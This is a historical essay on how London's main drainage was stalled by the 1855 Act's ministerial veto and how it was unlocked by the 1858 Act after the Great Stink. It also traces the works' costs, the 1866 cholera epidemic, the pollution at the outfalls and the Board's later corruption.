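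Hall also said at this meeting that he expected Parliament to refuse any contribution. The vestries protested, and on 16 November the Board resolved that charging London's ratepayers for the extension would breach the 1855 Act. A week later it asked Bazalgette, who had drawn up its plan, and two other engineers, George Parker Bidder and Thomas Hawksley, to judge between that plan and the referees'.

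On 6 April 1858 the three men recommended something close to the first plan, with outfalls at Barking Creek and Crossness. They argued that the sewage would soon lose its smell because the river there was four times as wide as at London Bridge and carried about 400 times as much tidal water as sewage. They thought nobody could say how long the referees' works would take or what they would cost, though they did not call them impossible. The proposed outfalls were nearer to London than the ones Hall had accepted in 1856.

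### Cost, payment, consent and the tide

When Parliament discussed the delay in July 1858, members gave different explanations for it on the same evening. Sir John Shelley said the whole difficulty had been money, because the 1855 Act lacked clause 141. William Tite thought the question would already have been settled without the minister's veto. Lord John Manners, who had succeeded Hall, said nobody could establish the point from which sewage would not return.

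The total cost explains the least about why the plan stalled. In his statements to the Commons, Hall never objected to the price of the Board's plans, and the Board voluntarily voted for works costing more than two million pounds. Even the referees' scheme would have cost about sixpence-halfpenny in the pound on a forty-year loan, or some 22 shillings a year for a house assessed at £40. That was more than double the burden of the Board's plan, but hardly ruinous for the richest city in the country. Borrowing was a more serious problem, as both Hall and the Board knew, but the Board never tested whether it could borrow because it had no approved plan to borrow for. If Hall had approved the first plan, the Board might well have spent the next year looking for a lender.

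The dispute over who should pay did more to stall the plan. The Board refused to spend Londoners' money on keeping sewage away from Kent and Essex, and Hall did not expect Parliament to spend the nation's. In October 1856 they were arguing over one or two million pounds on top of the cost of the basic scheme. The Board had already promised to build the longer sewer if the Treasury provided that sum, and Hall would then have had little reason to refuse it. The common account that the sewers were too expensive until the river stank is therefore partly right about the extension, but it doesn't explain why the cheaper scheme didn't start.

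The best explanation for that is the power to refuse consent. Hall defended returning the first plan by saying that he had "no option in the matter", and he was probably right about that plan. It put the southern outfall inside the metropolis, which the Act was meant to prevent, though Bazalgette later called the decision a refusal "upon a technical point". When Hall quoted section 135 in his letter, he left out the words "as they may think necessary". Those words let the Board choose its works, but it would be a stretch to read them as letting the Board discharge the sewage in London.

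His case was weaker for plan B, because section 135 was about where sewage entered the river and did not mention where the tide might take it afterwards. The defence fails for B*, because Hall had promised to accept those outfalls and told the Commons in December 1857 that they were not his reason for returning the plan. Section 136 allowed him to call in three more engineers and wait seven months for a larger scheme, but nothing in the statute required it. He may have been trying to protect himself, since he would have had to answer for any plan that failed, and he later called the veto a very troublesome duty.

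Hall claimed that his office had not caused a single day's unnecessary delay. By his own dates, he and his referees had the plans for about eight and a half of the 22 months between June 1856 and April 1858, and the Board spent the other thirteen and a half revising its plans or preparing its reply. If Halliday is right that the Board received the referees' report only in October 1857, rather than on 31 July as Hall said, Hall's share rises to about eleven months. Both figures understate the delay Hall caused, because the Board spent most of its share answering his refusals.

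The engineers had real grounds to disagree about the tide, because whether a float came back depended on the state of the tide when it was dropped in, and the wind could change the result. But everyone accepted that an outfall further down the river was safer, and even Thwaites preferred Sea Reach if cost was no object. Part of the quarrel was about what counted as success. Bazalgette asked how to keep sewage from returning to "the more densely inhabited portions of the metropolis", whereas the referees objected if it returned within the boundary at all. More float tests could not have settled which standard to use. Engineers often disagree like this and still build things, because somebody has the authority to decide. Under the 1855 Act, however, the Board and the minister could each reject the other's scheme.

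### Two foul summers and a new minister

The state of the river put little pressure on either side before 1858. On 7 July 1855, Faraday dropped pieces of white paper into the water from a steamboat between London Bridge and Hungerford Bridge at low water. Even in bright sunshine, they disappeared before they had sunk an inch. In his letter to *The Times* he warned that within a few years a hot season might give "sad proof of the folly of our carelessness". Hall's bill became law the following month, but the letter cannot have prompted it, because Hall had introduced the bill in March.

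In the summer of 1857 the smell reached Parliament. The Lord Chamberlain, a senior officer of the royal household, complained to Hall that the foul air had several times driven him off the terrace and that he often had to shut his office door. The government poured lime into the river. Parliament passed no law, perhaps because the lime was cheap and Hall could say that three eminent engineers were already working on the problem. The engineers reported that July, and the Board and Hall also disagreed about their report.

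Hall lost his post in February 1858, when the government fell over a matter unrelated to sewers. An Italian exile, Felice Orsini, had attacked the French emperor in Paris with bombs made in England, and Lord Palmerston, who was now Prime Minister, responded with a bill on conspiracy to murder. The Commons defeated him on it by 19 votes on 19 February, and he resigned. Lord Derby then formed a Conservative government without a majority, with Disraeli as Chancellor and Manners as First Commissioner. Some accounts wrongly attribute the change of government to a general election, but the last one had been in the spring of 1857 and the next was in 1859.

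Manners had not refused any of the Board's plans, so he had no earlier decision to defend. But he inherited the same veto, and the same wording about sewage "in or near the Metropolis" still applied. The outfalls that the Board's engineers recommended in April were again close to the boundary, and at the end of May the Board had still not adopted the engineers' report.

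## June to August 1858: how the Act passed

Ministers knew before the hot weather that the law blocked the scheme the Board recommended. On 10 May 1858, according to Hansard, a member asked Manners whether he meant to amend the 1855 Act so that London could adopt a scheme that did not comply with it. Manners replied that, for the moment, nobody had the power to go ahead with the Board's scheme.

A month later, on 11 June, a member named Brady complained that the smell had made it impossible to stay in the committee rooms or the library, and asked what Manners had done about it. According to Hansard, Manners said he was sorry to say that the Thames was "not in his jurisdiction". When another member, Mangles, raised the subject on 15 June, the House laughed. Hansard records that Manners then said the government had only "a sort of veto" over the Board's plans, and that no plan had reached him.

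Hansard's minutes list the first reading of Disraeli's bill on Thursday 15 July. Ministers had spent two weeks saying that the river was not their responsibility, and then taken nearly three more weeks to produce a bill. Some accounts date the bill's introduction a month too early, which makes it look as if ministers acted within four days of the first complaint.

### The debates of 25 and 28 June

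Both Houses debated the river on 25 June. In the Commons, a member named Stanley read out a letter from Goldsworthy Gurney, who ran the building's ventilation, saying he could no longer be responsible for the health of the House. Gurney had been drawing fresh air from a courtyard until the stench reached it too. Stanley also reported that a judge in the law courts next door had offered to adjourn after a surgeon swore that the air was dangerous to breathe, though the jurors said they noticed the smell more in the passages than in court. Another member wanted Parliament to finish the session somewhere healthier. He had crossed Westminster Bridge in an omnibus whose passengers held handkerchiefs to their noses and passed round a lady's smelling bottle.

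The smell at Westminster came partly from a broken local sewer, as well as from the rest of London's sewage. In a letter printed in Hansard, the Board told Manners that the outlet of the Victoria Street sewer had been under repair for three months, and that workmen had diverted much of its sewage into an older sewer beside Westminster Bridge. The Victoria Street sewer, which drained a third of a square mile, had a long history of problems and had cost £73,321 by May.

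Stanley blamed the deadlock on what he called a double government of the Board and the First Commissioner, and wanted the Crown to appoint a commission to do the work. Many peers wanted something similar. The Duke of Newcastle asked for a short Act to abolish the rival authorities and give their powers to one or more government appointees, and Earl Grey wanted two or three eminent engineers to start without waiting for Parliament to discuss their plan. According to Hansard, even the Earl of Malmesbury, speaking for the government, thought no corporation was up to the job. If Parliament had legislated that evening, it might well have taken main drainage away from the Board.

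Ministers did not want the work. Speaking for the government, Manners "distinctly" repudiated responsibility for it, and pointed out that the experts disagreed and that nobody could foresee the expense. Disraeli accepted a moral responsibility but no legal one. He blamed the Board's failure on a lack of funds and denied that double government had played a part. He also said he would ask Parliament for new powers before the session ended if they proved necessary, which was the first sign of a bill.

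On Saturday 26 June, the government had already approved putting 200 to 250 tons of lime a day into the sewers as a stopgap, at a cost of about £1,500 a week. On the Monday, Manners admitted that the Board might be exceeding its authority by using the lime, and offered a bill to protect the Board if so.

That Monday's debate, recorded in Hansard, was mostly about who should pay for the permanent works. London members said that direct local taxation could not raise the sum. One of them, Cox, said that men from all parts of the country were crying out about the smell in the House while several districts of London made no complaint, which he took as proof that the work was a national one. Blackburn answered that the people of a very large town had put dirt into their fine river and now wanted smaller and poorer towns to take it out for them. Bentinck would not object to the government helping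 London to borrow, as long as the nation could never have to repay the loan. Ministers proposed something close to this two and a half weeks later.

The Board was in less of a hurry. On 29 June, according to The Spectator, a London weekly, it told its chairman to deodorise the main sewers by treating the sewage with lime. A member also proposed adopting a main drainage plan. But in the Commons on 15 July, William Tite said he was astonished that the Board had decided a few days earlier to put off the question until October.

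### The bill of 15 July

Disraeli called the Thames a "Stygian pool" in the Commons, but most of his speech was about money. He said London's drainage was a local matter and London should pay for it. The works were unlikely to cost much less than £3 million. The bill would impose a special rate of threepence in the pound for forty years, which the Board could spend only on main drainage and purifying the river. The Treasury would guarantee a loan of up to £3 million at no more than 4 percent interest, so the state would pay the lenders if the Board failed to.

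The forty-year rate gave the Board a long-term income to borrow against. The state also guaranteed the debt, for lenders whose rules barred them from accepting a rate as security. Disraeli expected the guarantee to cost the Treasury nothing. To protect the Treasury from loss, the Board had to keep the money in a separate account at the Bank of England, under Treasury supervision.

The rest of the bill repealed every rule that required the Board to get approval for its works from the First Commissioner or Parliament, and set a deadline of the end of 1863 for finishing them, according to Hansard. Disraeli wanted to leave the Board "perfectly unshackled". Three weeks earlier he had denied that this double government was the problem, but his bill abolished it. Manners justified the change with the proverb that the man who pays the fiddler calls the tune.

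The government did not ask the House to approve a plan. John Locke compared the bill to *Hamlet* without the principal character, because Disraeli had described the foul river at length but had not said what would be built. The omission was deliberate. Manners thought the Commons could not judge between engineers, and ministers did not want to be held responsible for backing the wrong one.

### Threepence for forty years

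Disraeli said that the threepenny rate would raise about £140,000 a year. Threepence was one eightieth of a pound (240 pence), so London's property had to have an assessed annual value of about £11.2 million for the rate to raise that much. That was some 12 percent more than Hall's figure of March 1855.

Whether £140,000 a year could repay £3 million depends on the rate of interest. A borrower who makes *n* equal yearly payments of *A*, at an interest rate of *r*, can pay off a debt of

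*A* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*] ÷ *r*

Forty annual payments of £140,000 would pay off about £2.99 million at 3.5 percent interest, but only about £2.77 million at 4 percent, the highest rate the guarantee allowed. At 4 percent, threepence in the pound therefore fell about £230,000 short of the £3 million needed. The Board would have needed about £151,600 a year, or threepence farthing in the pound.

This calculation assumes that the Board borrowed everything on the first day, paid at the end of each year, collected the whole rate without expense, and saw no change in property values for forty years. The first assumption is unfair to Disraeli, who expected the Board to need about £300,000 every six months. At 4 percent, ten instalments of that size, with the first at the start, are equivalent to borrowing about £2.75 million on the first day. The rate would just cover that if the Board earned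 4 percent on any early receipts it did not yet need. Disraeli credited the result to "the magic influence of compound interest" and to a calculation by a person of the highest authority, whom he did not name. The arithmetic was right, but it left almost no margin if the works cost more than £3 million. The margin would grow if property values rose, as they seemed to have done since 1855.

London's ratepayers would hand over £5.6 million in all, and no single year's ratepayers would notice much of it.

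### From second reading to royal assent

By the bill's second reading on Monday 19 July, the worst of the smell had gone. Akroyd, who wanted to wait until members had read the evidence of a select committee on the Thames, remarked that the hot weather was over. Headlam had found no offensive smell between Chelsea and Westminster bridges the day before. Manners replied indignantly that only a fortnight earlier the opposition front bench had been threatening ministers with impeachment unless they settled the matter within twenty-four hours, and now members were accusing ministers of rushing. After a long debate one member moved to reject the bill, but nobody seconded him.

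On Thursday 22 July, Butler, who sat for Tower Hamlets in east London, proposed putting off the committee stage for three months, which would have killed the bill. He lost by 133 to 11. Later accounts often quote this vote. Hansard shows that it was on whether to go into committee, not on the bill's final passage.

In committee the government dropped the clause about outfalls. It would have required the Board to deodorise sewage for six months of the year if the outfall was at Barking Creek or opposite, and all year if it was nearer London. Disraeli explained the next day that ministers had included the clause to conciliate opponents, although it went against the principle of the bill. He said that if Parliament restricted the Board's choice and the works failed, the Board could blame Parliament.

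On 23 July, Puller tried to restore part of what the committee had removed. He wanted the Act to say that the tide must not bring sewage back inside the boundary. Without those words, he said, the Board could release untreated sewage immediately below it. Palmerston had missed the previous day's sitting and had not known that the clause was gone. He thought its removal made the amendment all the more necessary. Manners replied that the amendment was a roundabout way of fixing the location of the outfalls again, and the House rejected it, as Hansard records. Parliament thus left the Board to decide a question that Hall and the Board had argued over for nearly two years.

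| Subject | Bill as first presented | By the Lords' second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rate and guarantee | 3d. for forty years; £3 million at up to 4 percent | Unchanged |
| Approval of plans by the First Commissioner | Repealed | Unchanged |
| Outfalls | Deodorising rules that depended on the place | Dropped |
| Supervision of the works | A government inspector | Dropped |
| Who would run the works | The Board could delegate to six of its members | Power to delegate dropped |
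| Works in the riverbed | No Admiralty clause | Admiralty approval if they interfered with navigation |
| Nuisances | Forbidden | Home Secretary could also order an inquiry and a prosecution |

The Board was therefore not quite as free as Disraeli had said. Newcastle also complained that the Thames conservators, headed by the Lord Mayor, had secured clauses that would let them obstruct the Board. But ministers could no longer refuse the main plan simply because they preferred another.

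The Commons passed the bill on Saturday 24 July, and Hansard records no division at third reading. The Lords gave it a second reading on 27 July. The peer who introduced it told them they could hardly alter it, since the whole bill dealt with money, which was the business of the Commons. Habitats & Heritage's *The Great Stink* notes that the bill received royal assent on 2 August, the last day of the session.

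### The opponents' case

Most critics complained of haste. Headlam disliked discussing such a question in a poorly attended House at the end of a tiring session, when members were saying that they must at any rate do something. William Gladstone, then out of office, distrusted any major measure prompted by a momentary cause, especially one that appealed so directly to the senses. He suspected the House of acting from "restless haste" to escape personal inconvenience. Another speaker took him to mean that the smell was driving members' reasoning and that they seemed ready to pay too much.

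Gladstone had a more serious objection, about liability. The bill did not record that the Board had approved a scheme or that Londoners had asked for one. If the £3 million ran out, Londoners could tell Parliament that it had chosen the time and the method without consulting them, and ask it for the rest. Ministers never gave him a full answer, but removing the outfall clause and the inspector partly met his objection, because it left Parliament with fewer decisions for which it could be held responsible.

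Others did not trust the Board. The vestries chose its members, so ratepayers who disliked its spending could not vote them out. Robert Lowe said that it had yet to prove itself, and Stuart Wortley did not know the names of many of its members. Manners asked Wortley whether he could name half the corporation of Liverpool, and reminded Lowe that he had belonged to the government that created the Board. The reply to Lowe was fair, but it did not show that the Board could build sewers. Manners's better argument was that Parliament had set up a body to do this work and then withheld the power to do it. On the evidence of 1856 and 1857 he was largely right, although the Board's decision to wait until October did not help his case.

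Critics also said that the absence of a plan was a pretence. Everyone knew what the Board's engineers had recommended, and £3 million was their estimate. Members asked how ministers could know the cost if the Board had a free choice. Lowe called it "mere prudery" to say that the House did not know. According to Hansard, he expected pumping, deodorising and removing the waste to cost £151,000 a year. He converted that into a capital sum and added it to the £3 million, which made £7 million. The scheme of the government's referees would cost £6 million to build but only £40,000 a year to pump. That also came to £7 million, but the scheme would serve six million people instead of three and a half million. Lowe thought that London would outgrow the Board's sewers by 1871. His projection was reasonable, since at the average rate of growth between 1801 and 1851 the population would have been about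 3.4 million by then.

Robert Stephenson, an engineer and MP, answered that intercepting sewers divided London into zones, so the city could add another sewer as it spread outwards without disturbing the old ones. This dealt with new suburbs better than with more people and more water in the existing zones.

Some opponents wanted no great sewers at all. Coningham read the House a letter from F. O. Ward, who proposed to keep rainwater and sewage in separate pipes, send the rain to the river and sell the sewage to farmers for perhaps half a million pounds a year. Coningham said that the Board's system would cost £30 million, ten times the estimate, but did not show how he reached that figure.

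The complaint about Crown property was harder to answer, because palaces, dockyards, government offices and the Houses of Parliament drained into the Thames but paid no rates. Members were therefore asking householders in Lambeth and Hackney to pay for removing Parliament's own sewage. Disraeli agreed that such exemptions were bad in principle, but would not end them in this bill because a committee had only just reported on the subject. Butler's motion of 22 July was partly a protest against the exemptions.

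When the bill reached the Lords, Newcastle gave the best reply to the charge of haste. He was sceptical of the Board, which he said people were already calling "the Board of Words". He also thought that giving the work to a body committed to one scheme amounted to approving that scheme, whatever ministers said. But he supported the bill because, according to Hansard, he thought it better to proceed "even at the risk of making a false step" than to continue doing nothing.

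The strength of this argument depends on whether London could correct a mistake. Sir Joseph Paxton and Tite had both said in June that it could, because almost every plan followed the same line as far as Barking. The Board could build that far and extend the sewers towards the sea if the sewage came back. Lowe replied that building in two stages would cost about £9 million, against £4.5 million for a smaller version of the referees' scheme. But he seems to have included the future cost of pumping only in the first figure, so the real gap was probably smaller. He also didn't account for the effects of delay. London had already spent two years looking for the best outfall, and the select committee had just stopped work. Manners said this was mainly because it had no hope of getting through all the plans that people wanted to submit. Newcastle's argument was stronger unless one believed that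 another year of inquiry would produce the agreement that ten years had not.

### Why it took eighteen days

Gladstone suspected that members were trying to escape their own discomfort, and this has become the popular explanation. It fits the events of June quite well. The minister who denied responsibility for the river on the 11th was promising help by the 25th, after the stench had reached the courts and the chamber. Stanley said he was glad the evil had reached members, because the public was now more likely to get relief.

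The stench of 1857 had also reached Parliament, but it produced no law. On 30 July that year a member, Adderley, complained of a "pestilential stench" that came in at every riverside window every evening. According to Hansard, Hall answered that drainage was the Board's business, and he too mentioned the broken Victoria sewer. The summer of 1858 was evidently worse, so discomfort could still explain why the Act passed that year. The timing of the votes is stronger evidence against that explanation, since the Commons voted by 133 to 11 when the smell had largely gone. Discomfort got the government to promise a bill, but by July the air was bearable enough for members who wanted to delay it to do so.

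Fear of disease lasted longer than the smell. Speakers in June had talked of typhus, cholera and a second plague. On 19 July J. W. Henley, the President of the Board of Trade, still thought the river might start a pestilence any day, and on the 27th Newcastle warned that a less healthy season could bring a public calamity. Lord Portman, however, had thought panic a greater danger than the river, and Palmerston acknowledged that there had not been much illness. Fear gave members a reason not to wait for another summer, but it cannot have been enough by itself, because London had gone through three cholera epidemics without getting a main sewer.

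Parliament moved quickly because the session was about to end and it would not meet again until February. A bill that failed in July would probably have meant another summer without works. Once the Commons had gone into committee, it finished with the bill in three successive days, the last a Saturday. But Akroyd, Headlam and Gladstone all used the same deadline as a reason to put the bill off.

The change of ministry made the bill easier to pass. Derby's ministers had no refusals of their own to defend, so they could give up the veto without admitting a mistake. It helped at least as much that the men who had used the veto were now in opposition. Hall supported the bill because it restored the borrowing clause he had lost in 1855. Palmerston suggested on the first night how the House might pass it a day sooner. *The Thames*, an angry article in the Spectator of 24 July, accused the former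 ministers of helping to pass measures they had rejected in office. That was roughly true, and a government without a majority needed their help. But new ministers were not enough without the pressure of June. Manners at first gave the same answer as Hall had, and according to Hall, the Conservatives themselves had forced out his borrowing clause.

The best-supported explanation in the record for the Act's passage is its low cost to the Treasury. The June debates had divided London members, who wanted national money, from country members, who refused it, and either group could have obstructed a bill it opposed. Disraeli satisfied the country members by not spending national money, and he offered the London members a cheap loan. Several London members complained about Crown property and special taxes, but most of those who spoke accepted the bargain. On the first evening, Kendall, who chaired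 the select committee and disliked the bill, said the House was pleased because nobody outside London would have to pay, and he "was afraid that would carry the Bill".

Smell and fear forced ministers to act, and they had to finish before the session ended. The bill passed because ministers drafted it to settle who would pay, who would guarantee the loan and who would approve the plans, without requiring members to choose an outfall. Cost does not appear to have been the main obstacle, since Parliament did not accept in 1858 a price it had refused before. The scheme it backed cost little more than half as much as the one the government's engineers had recommended in 1857. Governments and Parliament had earlier withheld the state's credit. Malmesbury told the Lords in June that the Board's chairman had written to the previous Chancellor of the Exchequer in January 1857 asking for it, and had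 never received an answer.

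## 1859 to 1889: what the Act achieved and what it left undone

Work began in January 1859, five months after the Act passed. Bazalgette estimated the cost at £2,836,601, within the £3 million that Parliament had allowed. According to Halliday, the main drainage finally cost £4,107,277, about 45 percent more than the estimate.

The Act's deadline was the end of 1863. The Prince of Wales formally opened the system on 4 April 1865, when he started the pumping engines at Crossness, on the south bank. North of the river, the sewer for the low ground beside the Thames had no permanent pumping station until Abbey Mills opened in July 1868, and the western districts around Fulham and Pimlico waited until August 1875. The works were therefore more than a year late if measured to the formal opening, and nearly twelve years late if measured to August 1875.

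Much of the extra cost came from bad luck. The wet summer of 1860 reduced brick production, railway companies were buying bricks at the same time, and bricklayers' pay rose from five shillings a day to six or more after a strike. But the main drainage used 318 million bricks, and Bazalgette told the Board that the project's own demand had helped to push up the price of bricks by 40 to 50 percent.

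On the north side, the Board put part of the low-level sewer inside the new Victoria Embankment, which would also hold an underground railway. The railway company struggled to raise capital, which delayed the sewer.

In the west, Bazalgette had planned to deodorise the sewage of 21 square miles and release it near Chelsea Bridge, well inside London, which plainly broke the 1855 Act. The Board published this plan in 1859, but nobody objected until Fulham's medical officer, Dr Burge, noticed it in December 1862. Less than a month later, on 14 January 1863, a deputation of medical officers visited the Board, which at once agreed to build a pumping station instead, at an extra cost of £180,000. Before August 1858 the First Commissioner of Works would have had a chance to refuse the plan. Without that check, nobody caught the mistake for more than three years.

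### The second loan

On 13 June 1863 the Board's chairman, John Thwaites, asked Gladstone, now Chancellor of the Exchequer, for authority to borrow another £1.2 million. Gladstone had warned in 1858 that Londoners might come back to Parliament if the £3 million ran out. On 30 June he asked the Commons to extend the Treasury guarantee to £4.2 million. Hansard records that he blamed the price of materials and labour, and expected the Board to run out of money by the following February.

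In the Lords, Earl Fortescue, the former Lord Ebrington and an old critic of Bazalgette, called the works "enormously expensive" and expected them to fail, according to Hansard. The Lords gave the bill a second reading anyway, and it became the Main Drainage Extension Act 1863. Hansard shows that in March 1865 the Commons agreed to guarantee loans under a further Act that would give the Board more time to borrow. Many accounts, including Gresham College's *Sir Joseph Bazalgette, 1819-91*, put the cost of the works at £4.2 million. That matches the sum Parliament authorised, but the Board spent slightly less.

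The Board argued that rising property values would pay for the new loan. It estimated that London's assessed value was growing by £164,000 a year, but each year's growth would add only £2,050 to the annual yield of a threepenny rate. Repaying £1.2 million over forty years at 4 percent takes about £60,600 a year. At that pace, the added yield would take almost thirty years to reach that amount. Unless the £164,000 figure is wrong, the Board must have been counting on faster growth, levying the rate for longer or using money already in hand.

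Gladstone's warning proved partly true, since Londoners did return to Parliament, but they asked for more credit, and ratepayers still owed the debt. By August 1869 the Board owed nearly £8 million for all its works, and UK Parliament's *Metropolitan Board of Works (Loans) Act, 1869* let it borrow up to £10 million in total without a Treasury guarantee. In July 1869, according to Hansard, a speaker in the Commons credited the Board with saving London from spending £10 million on the rejected scheme, nearly twice what the government's engineers had estimated in 1857.

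### Cholera in 1866

On 27 June 1866 a labourer named Hedges and his wife died of cholera in Bromley by Bow, in east London. Their water closet emptied into the River Lea half a mile below a reservoir of the East London Water Company, and the rising tide could carry the sewage back towards it. The low-level sewer already ran through the district but was not yet in use because the Abbey Mills pumping station was unfinished. The epidemic killed 5,596 Londoners.

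William Farr, who compiled the national death statistics, saw that most of the dead had lived where this company supplied the water. The company's engineer told *The Times* that it had not supplied a drop of unfiltered water for several years. Two customers said they had found eels in their pipes. A government inspector, Captain Tyler, later discovered that a company carpenter had let water from an old open reservoir into the covered one three times that year, in breach of an Act of 1852. Tyler counted 4,363 cholera deaths between 1 July and 1 September, 93 percent of them in areas the company supplied wholly or partly.

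Farr compared the three latest epidemics. Halliday prints his figures as deaths per thousand people, but they can only be deaths per ten thousand.

| District, worst hit in 1866 first | 1866 | 1854 | 1849 | Main water company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepney | 116 | 48 | 62 | East London |
| St George's in the East | 97 | 36 | 42 | East London |
| Poplar | 89 | 42 | 71 | East London |
| Whitechapel | 76 | 45 | 64 | East London |
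| Mile End | 64 | 28 | 31 | East London |
| Bethnal Green | 63 | 23 | 90 | East London |
| All London | 18 | 46 | 62 | Several |
| Shoreditch | 11 | 23 | 76 | New River |

Unfinished sewers were not enough to cause this epidemic, though people often cite it as proof that the sewers worked. Ling, in *Some Lessons from the Historical Experience of Industrialised Countries*, a paper for Britain's National Audit Office, says that the East End was the only part of London seriously affected and the only part where Bazalgette's work was incomplete. The second claim is wrong, because the western districts were still unconnected and the low-level sewer was unfinished at Westminster too. Yet all the areas outside the East London company's supply had only 302 of the deaths that Tyler counted. Shoreditch, which was in the east but got most of its water from another company, did better than London as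 a whole.

Both failures were probably necessary to cause the epidemic. The missing pumping station left infected sewage in the Lea, and the company let contaminated water into its supply. Either finishing the sewer or obeying the law on reservoirs might have prevented most of the deaths. Londoners elsewhere were drinking filtered water by then, so their low death rate does not show how much the sewers protected them.

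Hamburg is a clearer comparison. Its sewers followed London's design but emptied into the Elbe beside the city, and residents drank unfiltered river water. Cholera killed 8,605 people there in 1892. Neighbouring Altona filtered water from the same river and avoided the outbreak, according to *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024). Halliday credits the main drainage with saving London from a similar epidemic that year. The drainage may have helped, but Altona's experience suggests that filtration could have been enough.

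Gallardo-Albarrán surveyed research on many countries and found that infant mortality fell by about 10 to 30 percent after cities got clean water and sanitation. That range covers both services, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Bazalgette's sewers. Troesken, Tynan and Yang (2018), in *London's mortality decline*, studied London's move to a constant water supply. In the 1860s more than 80 percent of Londoners had running water only part of the time and stored it in cisterns, often uncovered or beside the toilet. For every 5 percent increase in the number of households with a constant supply, deaths from waterborne diseases fell by 3 percent. Fewer than half of London's homes had a constant supply before 1886, so some of the improvement credited to the sewers probably came from constant water supply.

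London's death rate was 21.5 per thousand in 1872, before the western works opened, and 21.1 in 1891. That difference is too small to support *The Times*'s claim in 1891 that the great sewer had added twenty years to Londoners' "chance of life".

Still, the Act removed a real cause of disease for a largely mistaken reason. Most members who feared the river in 1858 blamed the smell, but people could catch cholera by drinking infected sewage, which the sewers took away. Ling notes that the miasma theory at least directed attention to filth. It was less useful for deciding what to do first, since it gave nobody a reason to inspect a water company's reservoir. It also made the epidemic of 1866 harder to understand. John Simon, the government's chief medical adviser, at first suggested that digging the sewers might have helped cause the epidemic by disturbing the soil. By 1870 he accepted that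 cholera spread through water.

### Sewage at Barking and Crossness

The river in central London improved quickly. The Board's report for 1865–66 described fish returning in large quantities between Vauxhall Bridge and the Pool, the stretch just below London Bridge. But the Commons had dropped the clause about deodorising the sewage, so it now entered the river untreated at Barking and Crossness, as people around Erith had feared.

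In May 1868 the vicar of Barking and 123 other residents complained to the Home Secretary. The engineer who investigated blamed Barking's own sewers and chemicals in a tributary. The Thames Conservators, who looked after navigation, then sought a law against releasing sewage that had not been deodorised, but obtained only an 1870 Act that required the Board to clear any mudbanks its outfalls created.

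In 1877 the Conservators' expert, Captain Calver, reported that the outfalls were creating foul new banks. He also pointed out that Bazalgette, when advising Glasgow, had called it "quite out of the question" to put unpurified sewage into the Clyde. Bazalgette replied that the banks of the Clyde were suitable for houses, while London's outfalls were surrounded by bone boilers and glue works. That difference was shrinking, as the population of Plumstead, near Crossness, grew almost fourfold between 1851 and 1881.

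On 3 September 1878 the pleasure steamer *Princess Alice* sank after colliding with a freighter just upstream of the outfalls, and more than 600 people died. Some people suspected that the water had poisoned passengers who might otherwise have survived. A chemist working for the Woolwich Board of Health concluded that the water could have killed people by making them vomit uncontrollably. But Woolwich had its own complaints about the outfalls, and he had shown only that such deaths were possible. The dispute became more bitter after the disaster and remained unsettled.

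Three arbitrators considered the mudbanks in 1879 and 1880. The Conservators nominated Douglas Galton, who as a government engineer in 1857 had wanted the outfalls much further away. He still joined the other two in clearing the Board, and they blamed the Conservators' own dredging. But their decision was only about mud, and the water remained foul.

The 1858 Act allowed the Home Secretary to order an inquiry. In December 1881 members of the Port of London's sanitary committee proposed asking him to order one, and in June 1882 the government appointed a Royal Commission. The Commission reported in January 1884 that releasing untreated sewage all year went against what Parliament had understood in 1858. Lord Derby, Prime Minister at the time, had told the Lords it was "generally understood, although there is no express provision in the Bill", that the sewage would be deodorised first. For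 nearly twenty years after the formal opening, the Board had mostly acted as if only the written provisions bound it.

In its final report, the Commission recommended separating the solids and either filtering the remaining liquid through land or piping it to Hole Haven, near the mouth of the river. The Board chose a cheaper method that Bazalgette had developed with its chemist, William Dibdin. The Board used lime and an iron salt to make the solids settle, released the liquid at the existing outfalls and shipped the sludge out to sea. It signed contracts of £406,000 for Barking in January 1887 and £259,816 for Crossness in May 1888.

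Parliament's refusal to choose an outfall in 1858 seems to have done less harm than its refusal to require treatment. The Commission thought it wrong to put untreated sewage into any part of the Thames, so it would have objected to the more expensive scheme of 1857 too. Bazalgette estimated that his method would cost £118,000, compared with £215,000 for piping the liquid to Hole Haven. These must be annual figures, since building the settling channels alone cost far more. Robert Lowe's 1858 forecast of £151,000 a year for pumping, deodorising and removing the waste was not far off. By waiting, London avoided about twenty years of treatment costs, while people downstream put up with the sewage.

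Lowe also forecast that London would outgrow the sewers by 1871, which was slightly early. Bazalgette had designed them for 3.45 million people, and London's population was 3.3 million in 1872 and over 4.2 million in 1891. After floods in Battersea and Wandsworth in July 1878, the *City Press* complained that the system "was designed for London as it was, not for London as it is". The Board had to build extra sewers for storm water.

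### Corruption and the end of the Board

In October 1886 the *Financial News* began exposing corruption in the Board's property dealings. The Board had bought the Pavilion music hall at Piccadilly Circus in 1879 to make way for a new street. Its chief valuer, F. W. Goddard, took secret payments from the hall's leaseholder. Goddard and the assistant surveyor, Thomas Robertson, helped the leaseholder get the lease of the new site for £3,000 a year, although someone else had offered £4,000. A corner of the site went to Robertson's brother for a public house. The Board investigated itself and decided only that Robertson had been "injudicious". In February 1888 the Commons voted for a Royal Commission, which found that the newspaper had understated the problem. The Commission also found corruption among architects who sat on the Board, but rejected the charge that the Board as a whole was corrupt.

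Parliament may have made this more likely by removing the minister's veto in 1858, but the connection seems weak. Halliday thinks the Act created a more powerful body than Parliament had intended in 1855, and a body with nobody above it may become careless. But the veto had covered only plans and large works, so even if it had survived, a First Commissioner who approved a new street would have had little reason to examine the rent of a building plot beside it. The scandal also came nearly thirty years later, in a different part of the Board's business.

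There is less evidence of wrongdoing in the main drainage contracts, where the loss of the veto mattered most. In 1863 Bazalgette favoured the contractor George Furness, who had bid £520,000 for part of the Victoria Embankment, over a rival who had bid £495,000. Bazalgette was also due a commission from Furness on a job in Odessa. A committee of the Board cleared him of dishonesty but disapproved of the arrangement, and he gave up the commission. He had real doubts about the rival's experience, but an outside inquiry would have been more convincing than the Board's own.

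The Board's indirect election, which dated from 1855, is a more plausible cause of its poor supervision. One critic calculated that voters could need twelve years to replace a single member. In Camberwell, nobody won more than 67 votes in a vestry election during the Board's first ten years. The vestries could restrain the Board when they cared to. In 1865, their protests stopped it from giving Bazalgette a £6,000 bonus.

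Removing the veto probably did more to prolong the pollution downstream than to cause the corruption. Barking and Erith were outside London and had no vestries to represent them on the Board, and after 1858 no minister could require the Board to protect them before approving its plans. Nearly nineteen years passed between the Barking petition and the first contract for treatment works.

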